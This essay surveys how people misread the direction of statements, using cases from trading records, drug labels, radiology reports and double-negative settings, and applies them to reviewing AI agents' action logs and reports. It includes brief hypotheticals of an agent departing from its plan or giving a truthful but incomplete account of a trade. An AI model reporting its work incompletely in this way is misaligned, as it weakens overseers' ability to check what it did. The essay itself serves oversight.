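Readers can also reverse a sentence's meaning to fit what they expect. A well-known example is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take it as advice never to ignore a head injury, and they can be quite sure of that reading. But the sentence has the same pattern as "No dog is too small to be dangerous", which means that any dog, however small, can be dangerous. The first sentence therefore means that any head injury, however trivial, can be ignored.

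One explanation is that readers allow for mistakes in what they hear or read. Researchers call this the noisy-channel account, and *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* expresses it with Bayes' rule. In simplified notation:

P(meant | read) ∝ P(read | meant) × P(meant)

The left side is the probability that the writer meant a particular thing, given the words the reader took in. It depends on how likely those words were if the writer meant it, and on how likely the writer was to mean it in the first place. Readers may therefore favor a probable meaning over an improbable one when a small slip would explain the wording. MIT News gives the example "The man gave the ice cream the child", where a reader may assume a "to" is missing. Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023), in *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*, propose that readers treat the head-injury sentence the same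 way.

Other researchers dispute this. *The Principle of Least Effort and Comprehension of Spoken Sentences* favours a simpler explanation, in which people save effort by processing the sentence shallowly and settling for a plausible meaning. Researchers also disagree about when the error occurs. People often answer incorrectly when asked who did what in "The dog was bitten by the man". According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, some researchers think that people misunderstand the sentence, and others think that they understand it but make a mistake while answering. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) gives the noisy-channel account some support, with a model that explains why some sentences with faulty comparisons fool people more than others.

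If the account is right, a reviewer who has read an agent's plan can easily make a wrong repair, reading the log as saying what the plan led them to expect. The last term of the formula in *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) depends on what a particular partner is likely to mean, and the plan gives the reviewer strong expectations about what the agent means. Reversing the meaning also takes only a small repair, such as adding or removing "not" or a minus sign.

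Some invented numbers show how strong the pull can be. Suppose a plan has made a reviewer 99% sure that the agent left backups on, and that a quick glance at the setting gives the wrong direction 5% of the time. The glance suggests that backups are off. There are two ways this could have happened:

- Backups are off and the reviewer read the line correctly: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095
- Backups are on and the reviewer misread it: 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495

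The chance that backups are really off is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%. The reviewer therefore has good reason to suspect a misreading and look again. If a second, independent look gives the same answer, the chance rises to 78%, and a third raises it to almost 99%. But looks by the same person may not be independent. If the plan affects how the reviewer sees the line each time, looking again will help less than it does in this calculation.

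Mentally correcting a sentence that seems to say the opposite of what was meant works well in conversation, because people do misspeak. It works badly on an action log, because the scaffold copies the call that the agent made. If the plan was to leave backups on and the log contains `disable_backups=true`, the agent most likely departed from its plan. An agent's report is more like conversation, because a language model wrote it and may have left out a "not". Mentally correcting a report is therefore sometimes right, and the reviewer can check the correction against the log.

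### A reviewer who has read the plan

The experimenters in the flight experiments told participants to react immediately, so the non-pilots responded in about half a second and the airline pilots in one or two seconds. People reviewing logs have more time, so much of the effect might disappear.

More time would probably not eliminate all of these errors, because people also make them when they have time to think. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked 162 people with some experience programming in Python to work out what ten short programs would print. Participants spent between 14 seconds and about four minutes on each program. One program picked certain numbers out of two lists, printed them, and then printed the numbers that the two *original* lists had in common. In 22% of answers, people had compared the shortened lists instead. One participant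 said this had seemed the logical next step.

More experienced programmers were more likely to make this error. Hansen and colleagues call the effect significant but print its p-value as below 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05, so the result needs some caution. Experience generally improved people's scores, and it made them less likely to be misled by another program, in which functions called `add_1` and `twice` appeared to change a number but left it as it was. Even so, around half of the participants got that program wrong. In an action log, a call named `enable_backups` that returned an error could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

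Layout can also create a false expectation. When Hansen and colleagues put two blank lines before the last instruction in a loop, 59% of people wrongly thought it was outside the loop, compared with 15% without the gap. Experience made no significant difference to this error.

Reviewers at a desk don't feel the bodily cues that mislead pilots, but a wrong expectation can cause errors without them, since the highest error rate in the table comes from a simulator that didn't move. A more important difference is that the pilot's display is ambiguous. Its tilted line looks like a pair of wings, whereas `disable_backups=true` has only one correct reading. Reviewers will therefore probably misread the direction of a plain log entry less often than pilots misread the attitude indicator. An entry that combines several reversals is closer to the pilot's case, because the reader has to work out the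 direction and may just assume it matches the plan.

In other respects a reviewer is worse off than a pilot. A pilot can see the mistake as soon as the aircraft rolls the wrong way, and in the light aircraft the wrong movements lasted less than a second on average. Misreading a log entry produces no such immediate sign. The airline pilots also stopped making the error after a few surprises, but a reviewer whose agents nearly always follow their plans has few surprises to learn from.

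Reading the plan first therefore probably makes reviewers miss some entries that contradict it, though we can't estimate how many from the cockpit figures. Even a small effect would matter, because it would hide the cases where the agent did the opposite of what it planned. An agent's report could create the same false expectation, especially if it describes the plan more closely than the work.

Reviewers could note the direction of each important action before they open the plan, then compare their notes with the plan. Keeping the plan from them would not solve the problem, because they need to know what the user wanted.

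## Buy, sell, long and short in trading records

A reviewer who has read a plan to exit an investment will probably assume that the first sample line, `sell 500 shares`, records the exit, although it opened a short position. "Sell" shows the direction of the change but not what the account holds afterwards. Trading firms have also reversed directions in their own records, sometimes millions of times, and regulators have published the details.

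### What "sell" leaves out

Four kinds of order cover the simple cases. Each order in this table is for 500 shares.

| Order | Position before | Position after | If the price then falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy to open | 0 | +500 (long) | The account loses |
| Sell to close | +500 | 0 | No effect |
| Sell short | 0 | −500 (short) | The account gains |
| Buy to cover | −500 | 0 | No effect |

A sale can therefore leave an account with nothing at stake or with a bet on a fall. Two formulas cover these cases and every mixture of them:

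position after = position before + quantity traded

gain = position after × change in price

Purchases count as positive quantities and sales as negative ones. If an account with no shares sells 500 and the price then falls by $4, the gain is (−500) × (−$4), or $2,000. The order gives only the quantity traded, so a reader also needs the position before the order to work out the position after it.

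Banks have partly solved this with codes. Deutsche Bank's *MiFID II Client FIX Interface Guide* lists the codes clients can use when they send orders in FIX, a standard message format for trading. Code 1 means buy, 2 means sell (long), 5 means sell short and H means "sell undisclosed". If a client hasn't said that it will flag short sales, the bank reports all of that client's sales as undisclosed rather than guessing which are short. But code 1 covers all purchases, whether they close a short position or open a long one, and a newcomer can't tell from the digits 2 and 5 that both are sales.

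### Crossing zero, and selling a put

Suppose an account is short 300 shares and the log shows `buy 500 shares`. The new position is −300 + 500 = +200. The first 300 shares close the short position and the other 200 open a long one, so the order is both a buy to cover and a buy to open.

Before the order, a $4 fall in the price would have earned the account $1,200, but after it the same fall would lose $800. A reader who knows that the account was short may well conclude only that "the agent covered the short". An agent could truthfully report the order that way, but the report would omit that the account is now long and loses money when the price falls.

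A reader who mistook this purchase for a sale would make a bigger error, putting the position at −800, which is 1,000 shares too low. Getting the side of an order wrong always makes the calculated position wrong by twice the size of the order, because the reader leaves out the real change and adds an equal one in the opposite direction.

Options give reviewers another chance to misread the direction of a trade. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, up to a set date. The holder gains if the share price falls, because they can still sell at the strike price. The seller of the put loses in that case.

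Say an agent sells one put on 100 shares with a strike price of $50 and receives $3 a share, or $300. If the shares are at $55 on the last day, the holder has no reason to sell them for $50, so the option lapses and the account keeps the $300. If the shares are at $40, the account has to pay $50 each for shares worth $40. It loses $1,000 on the shares, or $700 after subtracting the $300 it received.

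"Put" reverses the direction and "sell" reverses it back, so the agent's position gains when the price rises, by at most $300.

"Short" is ambiguous when an agent trades options. If an agent sells one put from an account that held none, the log will probably list the position as −1 put, or "short 1 put". This is correct, because the account gains if the put's price falls. But the put's price falls when the share price rises, so the account is also, in effect, long the share. The answer to "Is the agent short?" therefore depends on whether the question is about the option or the share. If the account already held one put and sold it, the sale closed a bet that the share would fall and left the account with no position.

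### Whose purchase is it?

Every trade is a purchase for one party and a sale for the other. A record marked "buy" therefore needs a rule about which party the label refers to, and the rule is easy to get wrong when a bank trades directly with its clients.

The Financial Express' *UK watchdog fines Deutsche Bank $8 million* (2014) describes contracts for difference as a way to trade on movements in a price without owning the asset. If a client buys such a contract on 500 shares from a bank, the bank has made a sale. If the bank then buys 500 real shares to protect itself against a rise in their price, its books contain both a sale and a purchase. Both entries result from what the client thinks of as one purchase.

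According to The Independent's *Did we buy or sell?*, Deutsche Bank's London branch reported its contracts for difference to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with buys and sells swapped. Firms have to report each transaction to the FCA, including whether it was a buy or a sell. The FCA's *Deutsche Bank fined £4.7m for failing to properly report transactions* states that the branch misreported 29,411,494 of these contracts between November 2007 and April 2013. That was every report it made on this type of contract, nearly 450,000 a month.

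The FCA attributed this to a coding issue that reversed the buy/sell indicator. Code that took the client's point of view where the regulator wanted the bank's would reverse the indicator but leave every price, quantity and date correct.

The FCA uses these reports to look for insider trading and market manipulation. A reversed indicator makes a suspicious purchase shortly before good news look like an unlucky sale. It also casts suspicion on people who innocently sold before the news, because they appear to have bought.

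The regulator fined the bank £4,718,800, or about 16 pence per report, after a 30% discount for settling early. It had already warned the bank privately about similar failures and had published extensive guidance on how to check reports.

The error may have lasted so long because it affected every report. Suppose an account buys 500 shares and later sells them. If the software reverses only the sale, the account appears to have bought twice and to hold 1,000 shares, which somebody is likely to question. If it reverses both trades, the account appears to have sold 500 shares short and bought them back, which leaves the correct balance of zero. When an account starts from zero, reversing every trade turns a position of *q* into −*q*, and nothing in the record shows which is right.

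As with other record errors, someone has to check a source outside the record, such as the client's confirmation. But a complete reversal is easy to test for, including in an agent's log, because comparing one trade with the broker's statement reveals it.

### Sales marked from an outdated position

Occasional reversals are harder to find this way. The best-documented example comes from Citadel Securities, one of the largest US trading firms.

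US rules require brokers to mark every order to sell shares as long or short (or, in special cases, "short exempt"). A sale can be marked long only if the seller has a net long position in that share, so the mark depends on the seller's position before the order. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2023), found that Citadel Securities marked some short sales as long and some long sales as short between September 2015 and September 2020. The SEC estimated that the firm mismarked millions of orders.

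The cause was a delay in the firm's count of its own shares. With invented numbers, it worked like this:

1. A client asks the firm to buy 1,000 shares.
2. The firm buys them in the market in small batches, and sells each batch on to the client at the same price. Its own position ends up unchanged.
3. The position system counts each market purchase immediately. But this client has asked for one report at the end instead of one per batch, and the code holds back the sales to the client until that report goes out. This can take minutes or hours.
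4. Meanwhile, the system overstates the firm's position by up to 1,000 shares. If the firm really owns none and sells 200, the system marks the sale as long when it is short.

When the client is selling, the system counts the firm's sales in the market but not its purchases from the client, so it can make the opposite error and mark a sale of shares the firm owns as short. In both cases, the delay matters only if the firm's position is close to zero. A firm that owns a million shares is long even if the count is off by 1,000.

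The word "sell" was correct on every Citadel Securities order, but the software had the wrong information about the position before the order, which `sell 500 shares` doesn't show. An agent's log could easily go wrong in the same way if several agents traded in one account and the software updated the position late.

The firm had checks that might have caught this. It had to review its order-marking system, including the programming logic, every year. It also used two automated tools daily to compare the marks with a separately calculated position, based on official start-of-day holdings. Neither the reviews nor the tools caught the error in five years. Employees found it during an internal compliance review in September 2020 and fixed the code three business days later. By then, the firm had given wrong marks to regulators who had asked for its trading data.

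The error was probably harder to notice because it went in both directions, so the overall share of sales marked short may hardly have changed. It was probably also hidden because the position was right again once the client's report went out, so anyone who compared holdings overnight would have found that they matched.

Citadel Securities paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. A spokesperson, quoted in The DESK's *Coding error triggers US$7 million fine for Citadel*, said the error had affected a "de minimis percentage" of order markings and had not harmed the quality of clients' trades. The SEC agreed that the error had affected only a small fraction of the firm's orders, which for a firm of this size can still be millions, and that the firm had not benefited from the delay.

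In both cases, the record itself was wrong. The cases therefore show how long a reversal can go unnoticed in review, but not how often people misread a correct entry. They are also unlikely to be typical, since a firm that notices a reversal quickly can fix it before it becomes a regulatory case.

### The missing minus sign at Fidelity

An error at the investment company Fidelity is closer to a misreading, because a person had the correct figure and wrote it down with the opposite sign. In November 1994, Fidelity estimated that its Magellan fund, then the largest mutual fund in the United States, would pay out $4.32 per share at year's end. In December it said there would be no payment and blamed a calculation error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Magellan to Have No Dividend*.

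Fidelity's president, J. Gary Burkhead, explained the error in a letter to shareholders. Kathy Godfrey, a shareholder, quoted the letter in RISKS Digest (1995), a newsletter about computer failures. To make the estimate, a tax accountant had to copy the fund's net gain or loss from its financial records to a separate spreadsheet. The records correctly showed a net capital loss of $1.3 billion, but the accountant left out the minus sign. This turned the loss into a gain and made the spreadsheet wrong by $2.6 billion.

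A wrong sign makes a total wrong by twice the entry's amount, just as an order on the wrong side makes a position wrong by twice the size of the order. So if two totals that should agree are $2.6 billion apart, and one of the entries is $1.3 billion, the sign of that entry is the first thing to check.

It isn't clear whether the accountant misread the loss as a gain or read it correctly and left out the minus sign. Either way, the first reviewer missed the error, and may have done so because a gain looked normal. Magellan had paid out $7.25 per share in 1993 and another $2.77 in May 1994, of which $2.64 was capital gains, according to Deseret News (1994). Accountants also don't usually write a plus sign in front of a gain, so a loss without its minus sign looks like an ordinary gain.

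Staff found the error when they prepared the payment, a process that included a review by outside auditors. Fidelity said it would check future estimates just as thoroughly. Another contributor to the digest, Arthur Flatau, joked that he had once entered a $1.3 billion cheque as a deposit and soon started bouncing cheques. People who make this mistake with their own money find out when it runs out, but Fidelity's estimate could stay wrong for weeks because nobody had to pay it yet.

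### Trades on the wrong side

Confirmed cases of a trader buying instead of selling are hard to find. The famous entry errors are in size, price or unit. In 2005, Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares for 1 yen each. In 2018, as BNN Bloomberg recounts, Samsung Securities tried to pay its employees 1,000 won for each share they held but gave them 1,000 shares instead. The New Daily (2014) describes a Lehman Brothers trader in London who keyed in £300 million instead of £3 million. All three firms traded or paid in the direction they intended.

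Lists of famous trading errors would look much the same whether traders picked the wrong side rarely or every day. An order for a hundred times the intended amount can move the whole market and make the news. An order of normal size on the wrong side looks like any other order, and a trader who notices quickly can correct it at little cost. Automatic limits on order size don't catch these errors either. The New Daily reports that the Australian regulator fined ABN AMRO for failing to switch on a check of trade limits, but a size limit would let through a purchase of 500 shares that should have been a sale.

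One expensive action error, in the terms used here, reversed a vote rather than a trade. The investment firm T. Rowe Price opposed the buyout of the computer maker Dell because it thought the price was too low, but its shares counted as votes in favour. Morris (2016), in *Computer Error Costs T. Rowe Price $190 Million in Dell Buyout Settlement*, attributes this to a computer error. A judge later ruled that the deal had undervalued Dell by $6 billion, but by law Dell had to compensate only the shareholders who had voted against the deal. Fortune (2016) reports that T. Rowe Price paid its clients $194 million of its own money to make up for the compensation they missed.

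The losses at Codelco, Chile's state copper company, are a more doubtful case. Its head of futures trading, Juan Pablo Dávila, lost around $200 million, mostly in late 1993. He said he had made a trading mistake and then speculated to make up for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chile Charges Ex-Trader With Fraud*. The Northern Miner's *LATIN AMERICAN SPECIAL* (1994) repeated reports that he thought he was making a profit when he was losing money, and that the mistake took several weeks to come to light. If so, he may have misread the direction of his position.

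There are good reasons to doubt this account. Chile's public auditor, the Contraloría General de la República, gives a more ordinary explanation in its *Informe Preliminar de la Auditoría de Operaciones de Mercados de Futuros* (1994). Codelco held short positions because it expected the price of copper to fall, but the price rose from September to December. Dávila also had reasons to present his losses as an accident. According to *In the matter of Sogemin Metals Inc*, an order from the US futures regulator, the CFTC, he had taken secret payments from a broker's commissions and later went to prison for tax evasion.

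The audit is better evidence about how people review trades. Dávila entered his own trades in a spreadsheet that the company used for its controls and accounts, and nobody checked it against another source. When the auditors compared the company's records with statements from ten of its brokers, they found discrepancies with all ten, and 256 trades were missing from the records. Codelco's president told employees that the company's internal controls, supervisors and outside auditors had all failed to give warning.

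There seem to be no published reports of people misreading an AI trading agent's positions. But a reviewer who relies on the agent's own report is relying on the trader's account of the trades, as Codelco's controllers did. The action log is better evidence because the scaffold writes it, but it may still record trades from the wrong party's side or start from an outdated position. A reviewer can check both the report and the log against the broker's statement, which is a separate record of the same trades.

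## Negative wording and wrong sides in medicine

A trading firm can usually correct a reversed entry after finding it, but a doctor who misreads a drug label may inject the drug seconds later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore advises manufacturers on how to word their labels, including advice about the word "not".

### "Not for intrathecal use"

The FDA's *Safety Considerations for Container Labels and Carton Labeling Design* (2022) reports that readers have mistaken the warning "Not for intrathecal use" for "For intrathecal use". An intrathecal injection goes into the spinal canal, where some drugs that doctors can safely give into a vein are deadly. One is the cancer drug vincristine, which patients often receive alongside methotrexate, a drug that doctors can inject into the spinal canal. *Help Prevent Fatal Error During Lifesaving Cancer Treatment* (2013) explains that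 death is almost certain if somebody injects vincristine there instead. Picking up the wrong drug is an error of target, but a doctor who misread the label's warning as permission could do the same harm.

The FDA says people easily overlook "not", even when it is in capitals, bold or underlined. It recommends naming a drug's permitted route, as in "for intravenous use" (into a vein). If a manufacturer can't avoid a negative statement, it should put that statement after the affirmative one. For warnings, the FDA prefers wording such as "Fatal if given by any other route".

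Its reasoning is that people don't read every word. A hurried reader who misses "not" in "Not for intrathecal use" will think the label recommends the deadly route, but one who misses "only" in "For intravenous use only" will still see a safe route. The affirmative label is therefore safer even if people skip words in both equally often. Similarly, a reviewer who misses "not" in an agent's report that it "Did not delete the staging table" will read the opposite, while "The staging table still exists" means much the same without "still".

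The FDA offers less evidence about how often people misread negative statements. The passage on such statements in its nonbinding guidance cites three handbooks, on ergonomics, warnings and web design. The FDA also drew on public comments and reports of errors with drugs already on sale, but it doesn't say how many cases there were. Like the survey of pilots' instrument errors, such reports can show that people have misread "Not for intrathecal use", but not that they misread it more often than an affirmative label.

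One patient's death shows how hard it is to tell whether negative wording caused an error. *Surgeon looks at label, 'sees' what he expects* describes a 2013 spinal operation at Tufts Medical Center in Boston, during which the surgeon asked for a special dye. The pharmacy didn't have it and sent another. The surgeon checked the label, which said "not for intrathecal use", and injected the dye into the patient's spine. She died the next day. The surgeon may have overlooked the "not", but the hospital's chief medical officer said that the surgeon had seen the name of the dye he expected. If so, he might well have missed a warning worded affirmatively too.

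There seems to be no published experiment comparing affirmative and negative versions of the same drug warning. The nearest evidence comes from tests of whether patients understand the warning stickers on prescription bottles. In one study, summarised by 20/20 Magazine, patients understood "Take with food" best and did worst on two long warnings, one of which began "Do not take dairy products". But that warning also named three kinds of product and a time limit, and required a high-school reading level, so the "not" may have contributed little to the misunderstanding.

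Affirmative wording didn't guarantee understanding either. 90.7% of the patients had difficulty with "For external use only", although it was written at a first-grade reading level. The word "external" may be the cause, and a study covered in *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* recommends replacing it with "on your skin". Unfamiliar wording is less of a problem for the FDA's advice, because doctors and nurses know what "intravenous" means. It would matter more in an agent's report that replaced a plain "not" with an affirmative term the reader didn't know.

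The best support for the FDA's advice is therefore indirect. It comes from the laboratory experiments in which people made more mistakes on sentences with "not", and from the argument about how a label reads when someone misses a word.

### Hold, resume and discontinue

Hospital staff also follow orders that change a treatment already under way. Holding a drug means pausing it, discontinuing it means ending it, and resuming it means starting it again. As with "sell", the state that results from "resume" depends on what came before.

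ISMP Canada's *Medication Safety Alerts* reprints a case from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit organisation that collects reports of medication errors. A woman who had already had a stroke was taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Before a bowel examination, a doctor wrote an order to hold the warfarin. The pharmacist entered the drug as discontinued so that it would disappear from the nurses' list of drugs to give. After the examination, the doctor ordered staff to "resume all meds". The pharmacist restarted the drugs still on record, which no longer included warfarin. Six days after her last dose, the woman had another stroke.

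The pharmacist discontinued the warfarin instead of holding it, which didn't reverse the order's meaning. The woman got no warfarin that night either way, and the two actions differed only in what "resume" would do the next day. In this report's terms, it was a record error that later caused an omission. An agent could make the same error by removing a backup job during a database move and then restarting "all existing jobs", which would no longer include the backup. ISMP suggested printing a daily summary of both active and discontinued drugs, which might have alerted the doctor.

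Vague orders can also keep patients on a drug that should be stopped. ISMP previously reported that an order to "continue same meds" for patients leaving intensive care led staff to keep giving them paralysing drugs after removing their breathing tubes, and that some of the patients died.

Leaving a drug off a list doesn't reliably stop a patient from taking it either. In a case from AHRQ PSNet's *Discontinued Medications*, a hospital stopped a man's warfarin because of bleeding around his brain. It left the drug off his discharge list but didn't include an instruction to stop taking it. A few days after he got home, his pharmacy sent him more by post. He was confused, but he started taking it again. A brain scan showed no new bleeding, and staff then added warfarin to his allergy list with the comment "Never to be resumed". An action log similarly has no entry for something an agent leaves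 alone.

*CancelRx implementation* cites a 2012 finding that pharmacies later dispensed up to 5% of the drugs that prescribers had discontinued. But these aren't reading errors if the pharmacy never received the instruction to stop.

An instruction to stop a drug may reach the pharmacy in a message meant for something else. US prescribers can cancel a prescription with a dedicated electronic message, but only if their software and the pharmacy's both support it. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, searched 1.4 million messages for *new* prescriptions and found instructions to stop or change a drug in 9,735 of them (0.7%). Most were in the notes, where a pharmacist might not look for them. Eight were in the field for the drug's name, including "Vistaril oral 25 mg capsule discontinued". That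 message was an order to supply the drug, but its text meant the opposite. The researchers didn't measure how many of these instructions pharmacists missed.

They first searched 200,000 messages for terms such as "stop" and "DC", and 4,106 of the 4,579 hits were false. For example, "DC" matched the drug name Adcirca. The final search used 41 terms and 52 exclusions, including "do not stop" and "do not discontinue", which contain a keyword but have the opposite meaning. A search of agents' reports for "deleted" would likewise return sentences in which an agent denies deleting anything.

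A structured command may work better than a message that somebody has to interpret. In *Standardizing Anticoagulant Hold Orders in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, Beebe (2026) studied how staff in a group of ten hospitals paused anticoagulants such as warfarin. Staff could press a hold button in the records system or write a "communication order" to colleagues. In September 2024, the medication error rate was 15.05% for communication orders and 0.13% for the button.

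Some of that difference may have other causes. Staff chose which method to use, and the button had a fault that affected holds arranged in advance, so the more complicated cases may have been sent as messages. The rates also don't separate reversals from other errors. Still, only very large differences between the cases could explain a gap of that size.

### Symbols and abbreviations

Shorter notation can cause reversals as well. ISMP (2024) publishes a list of abbreviations and symbols that have contributed to harmful or potentially harmful errors. Most of them lead to errors of size or target, such as a tenfold overdose when somebody overlooks a decimal point. A few can reverse the meaning:

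| Written | Intended meaning | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| > or < | More than, or less than | The opposite |
| ↑ or ↓ | Increase, or decrease | The opposite |
| D/C | Discharge | Discontinue |
| NoAC | New oral anticoagulant | No anticoagulant |
| Na bicarbonate | Sodium bicarbonate | No bicarbonate |

ISMP lists two problems for the first two rows. Readers sometimes mistake a correct symbol for its opposite, and writers sometimes pick the wrong symbol. These correspond to reading errors and record errors. ISMP marks the arrows as mainly a problem in handwriting, but it doesn't mark "more than" and "less than" that way, so typing those two symbols doesn't seem to remove the risk. An agent's log may well contain a condition such as `sell if price < 50`, where the symbol determines whether the agent sells after a fall or a rise. ISMP recommends writing the words out.

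"D/C" is dangerous because it can mean "discharge" or "discontinue", and both make sense above a list of drugs. The patient should go home with the drugs if it means "discharge" and stop taking them if it means "discontinue". ISMP Canada's *Dangerous Abbreviations, Symbols and Dose Designations* (2016) describes "D/C" for "discharge" as the riskier use, since a list of drugs often follows a discharge order. It suggests "Home" and "Stop" as short replacements.

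In the last two rows, the reader sees a "no" that the writer didn't intend. Readers can therefore reverse a line by reading in a negative as well as by overlooking one. Abbreviated names in software allow the same mistake. A field called `no_backups` with the value 1 could mean that there is one backup, if "no" is short for "number", or that there are none.

ISMP's list is based on reported cases, so it can't show how common any of these misreadings is. Larger studies of medication errors don't show this either. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors* (Manias, Street and colleagues, 2021) analysed 11,540 errors that staff reported at 16 Australian hospitals. In 3,726 of them (32.3%), somebody had misread an order or hadn't read it. That percentage isn't a rate of polarity errors, because the category combines misread with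 unread orders and doesn't distinguish a reversed instruction from a wrong dose. It is also a share of reported errors, not of all orders.

At least one formal list of errors includes reversals. Shawahna, Abbas and Ghanem (2019), in *Medication transcription errors in hospitalized patient settings*, asked 64 health professionals, mostly nurses, what counts as an error when a nurse copies out a doctor's orders. The respondents agreed on 69 situations, including copying out a drug that the doctor has cancelled or put on hold. A hospital that used those categories could count such reversals separately.

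### Left and right in radiology reports

Radiology has better numbers because researchers have counted both the errors and the reports. A radiologist examines a scan or an X-ray and writes a report for the doctor treating the patient. Sometimes the report gives the wrong side, such as a fracture of the left leg when the right one is broken. This closely resembles a polarity error, since there are two opposite values and the wrong one looks normal. It also involves a point of view, because radiologists usually view an X-ray as if they were facing the patient, with the patient's left on their right.

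In *RadCLARE*, Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025) studied finalised reports at a hospital in Wuhan before and after it introduced an automatic checker. The checker combines a language model with rules about which terms belong together, and it alerts the radiologist within seconds. In the year before the checker, 363 of 571,264 reports (0.06%) confused left and right. Over the next 16 months, 212 of 873,030 did (0.02%).

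The hospital had no comparison group, so changes in staff, training or workload could explain part of the fall. The error counts are also doubtful, because the researchers didn't have the resources to check every report by hand and appear to have used the checker's totals. When radiologists checked 1,000 of the earlier reports by hand, they found 35 side confusions, about 55 times as many as expected from the overall rate. The paper describes these reports as a random sample and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The checker caught 27 of the 35 errors (77%), its lowest rate for any type of error, but missing a quarter of them can't account for a 55-fold gap. Either the sample contained unusually many errors or the full count missed most of them, so 0.06% may be far too low.

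If the checker produced the totals, they also exaggerate the improvement. The counted side confusions fell by 62%. If the checker can detect 77% of side confusions and the rest remained as common as before, the true fall is 0.62 × 0.77, or about 48%.

A manual count in Taiwan gave a much higher rate. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist read 10,000 X-ray reports from three hospitals and found clear side errors in 120 (1.2%). The rate may be higher partly because all of these reports followed an order that named a side.

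Errors were more common in reports on several examinations (1.47%) than in reports on one (0.57%). In a report on a chest and a left shoulder, "right clavicle fracture" makes sense under the chest heading, because a chest X-ray shows both collarbones, but it must be wrong under the left shoulder heading. Similarly, someone reading a log that covers several trading accounts has to work out which account each "buy" or "sell" belongs to.

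### Automatic checks for reversals

Weng and colleagues also tested automatic checkers on 1,804 reports from a hospital whose data they hadn't used for development. Eighteen of the reports contained side errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 16 of them but raised about 57 false alarms. In a second system, GPT-4o only extracted the body parts and sides, and fixed rules then flagged conflicts. This system also caught 16 errors, with seven false alarms.

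On an artificial test, 98% of GPT-4o's alarms had been correct, compared with 22% at the real hospital. The researchers built the test by copying 889 correct reports and reversing one "left" or "right" in each copy, so exactly half of the reports contained an error.

Most of that drop comes from how rare real errors are. On the artificial test, GPT-4o raised false alarms on about 18 of the 889 correct reports, or 2%. The real hospital had 1,786 correct reports, so the same rate would produce about 36 false alarms. GPT-4o caught 16 real errors there, so 16 of 52 alarms, or 31%, would be correct. Its actual false alarm rate at the hospital was 3.2%, which lowers the figure to 22%. A checker for agents' logs would have the same problem if reversals are rare, even if it does well on a test in which half the entries are wrong.

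Some radiology reports contain a polarity error in the strict sense, where one part affirms what another denies. The findings may describe a clear fracture line, for example, while the conclusion says there is no definite fracture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, looked for such contradictions and other errors in 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming. After two experts labelled the errors, the researchers tested Alibaba's language model Qwen3. It found 93% of the contradictions, and 75% of those it reported were real.

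It did better on confusions of left and right than on contradictions, with F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.83. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that contradictions are harder because the model has to reason across several sentences.

| Checker | Error | Share of errors caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
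|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' checker | Wrong side | 77% | Not reported separately |
| GPT-4o alone (Weng and colleagues) | Wrong side | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4o with rules (Weng and colleagues) | Wrong side | 89% | 70% |
| Qwen3 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | Contradiction | 93% | 75% |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the hospitals, languages and mixtures of errors differed. The two 89% figures also rest on only 18 errors.

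In the Kunming study, 4.6% of reports still contained at least one error after a senior radiologist had reviewed every report as part of normal work. In a separate test, three radiologists read 300 reports that all contained errors. They found and correctly classified 67%, 53% and 45% of the errors, compared with 96% for Qwen3. A radiologist who spotted an error but put it in the wrong category got no credit. On contradictions and omissions together, the radiologists scored between 51% and 62%, so these errors were hard for people even when finding them was the whole task.

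None of these checkers can detect a reading error. Checking only the text also misses a reversal repeated throughout the report. If a report on a broken right leg has "left" in both the findings and the conclusion, the text is consistent, and somebody has to look at the doctor's order or the X-ray to catch the mistake. Even when a checker finds a contradiction, it may not be clear which part is wrong, though an agent's action log is usually better evidence than its report.

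## Double negatives in settings, questions and code

The FDA's advice deals with a single "not" on a label. Settings, survey questions and program code often contain two reversals, and frequently neither is the word "not". In `disable_backups=false`, for example, the reversals are "disable" and "false". Reviewers can meet double negatives like this in the settings an agent changes, the questions it asks and the code it writes.

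### Questions, switches and flags

Three forms are common:

- **A question whose "no" means yes.** An agent asks, "Should I skip the backup?" A user who answers "no" gets a backup.
- **A switch whose label names the thing it switches off.** When the switch "Do not share my data" is on, sharing is off.
- **A flag with a negative name.** A flag is a setting that is either true or false. With `disable_backups=false`, backups are on.

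A log can make an answer easier to misread by separating it from the question. Suppose an agent asks, "Do you object to my deleting the staging table?" and the log stores the reply as `user_response="no"`. The user has given permission, but a reviewer who sees only the reply will probably think the user refused.

It's easy to mistake what a switch's "on" or "off" describes. If a settings page shows "Do not share my data: off", a hurried reader may think sharing is off when it is on.

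Counting reversals gives the right answer only when there are exactly two states, and permissions often have more. If an agent removes a rule that denied a colleague access to a folder, the colleague may still be locked out, because many systems refuse access unless another rule allows it. A reviewer who reads the removal as a double negative could wrongly conclude that it granted access.

### The Roper poll

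The best-known case of a double negative misleading people is an opinion poll. In November 1992, the Roper Organization asked Americans, on behalf of the American Jewish Committee, whether it seemed "possible" or "impossible" that the Nazi extermination of the Jews "never happened". People who were sure that it happened had to answer "impossible". In March 1994, Roper repeated the survey but changed the second option to let them say they felt certain that it happened. The source is JTA's *New Ajcommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust; Refutes Earlier Survey* (1994).

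| Answer | 1992 wording | 1994 wording |
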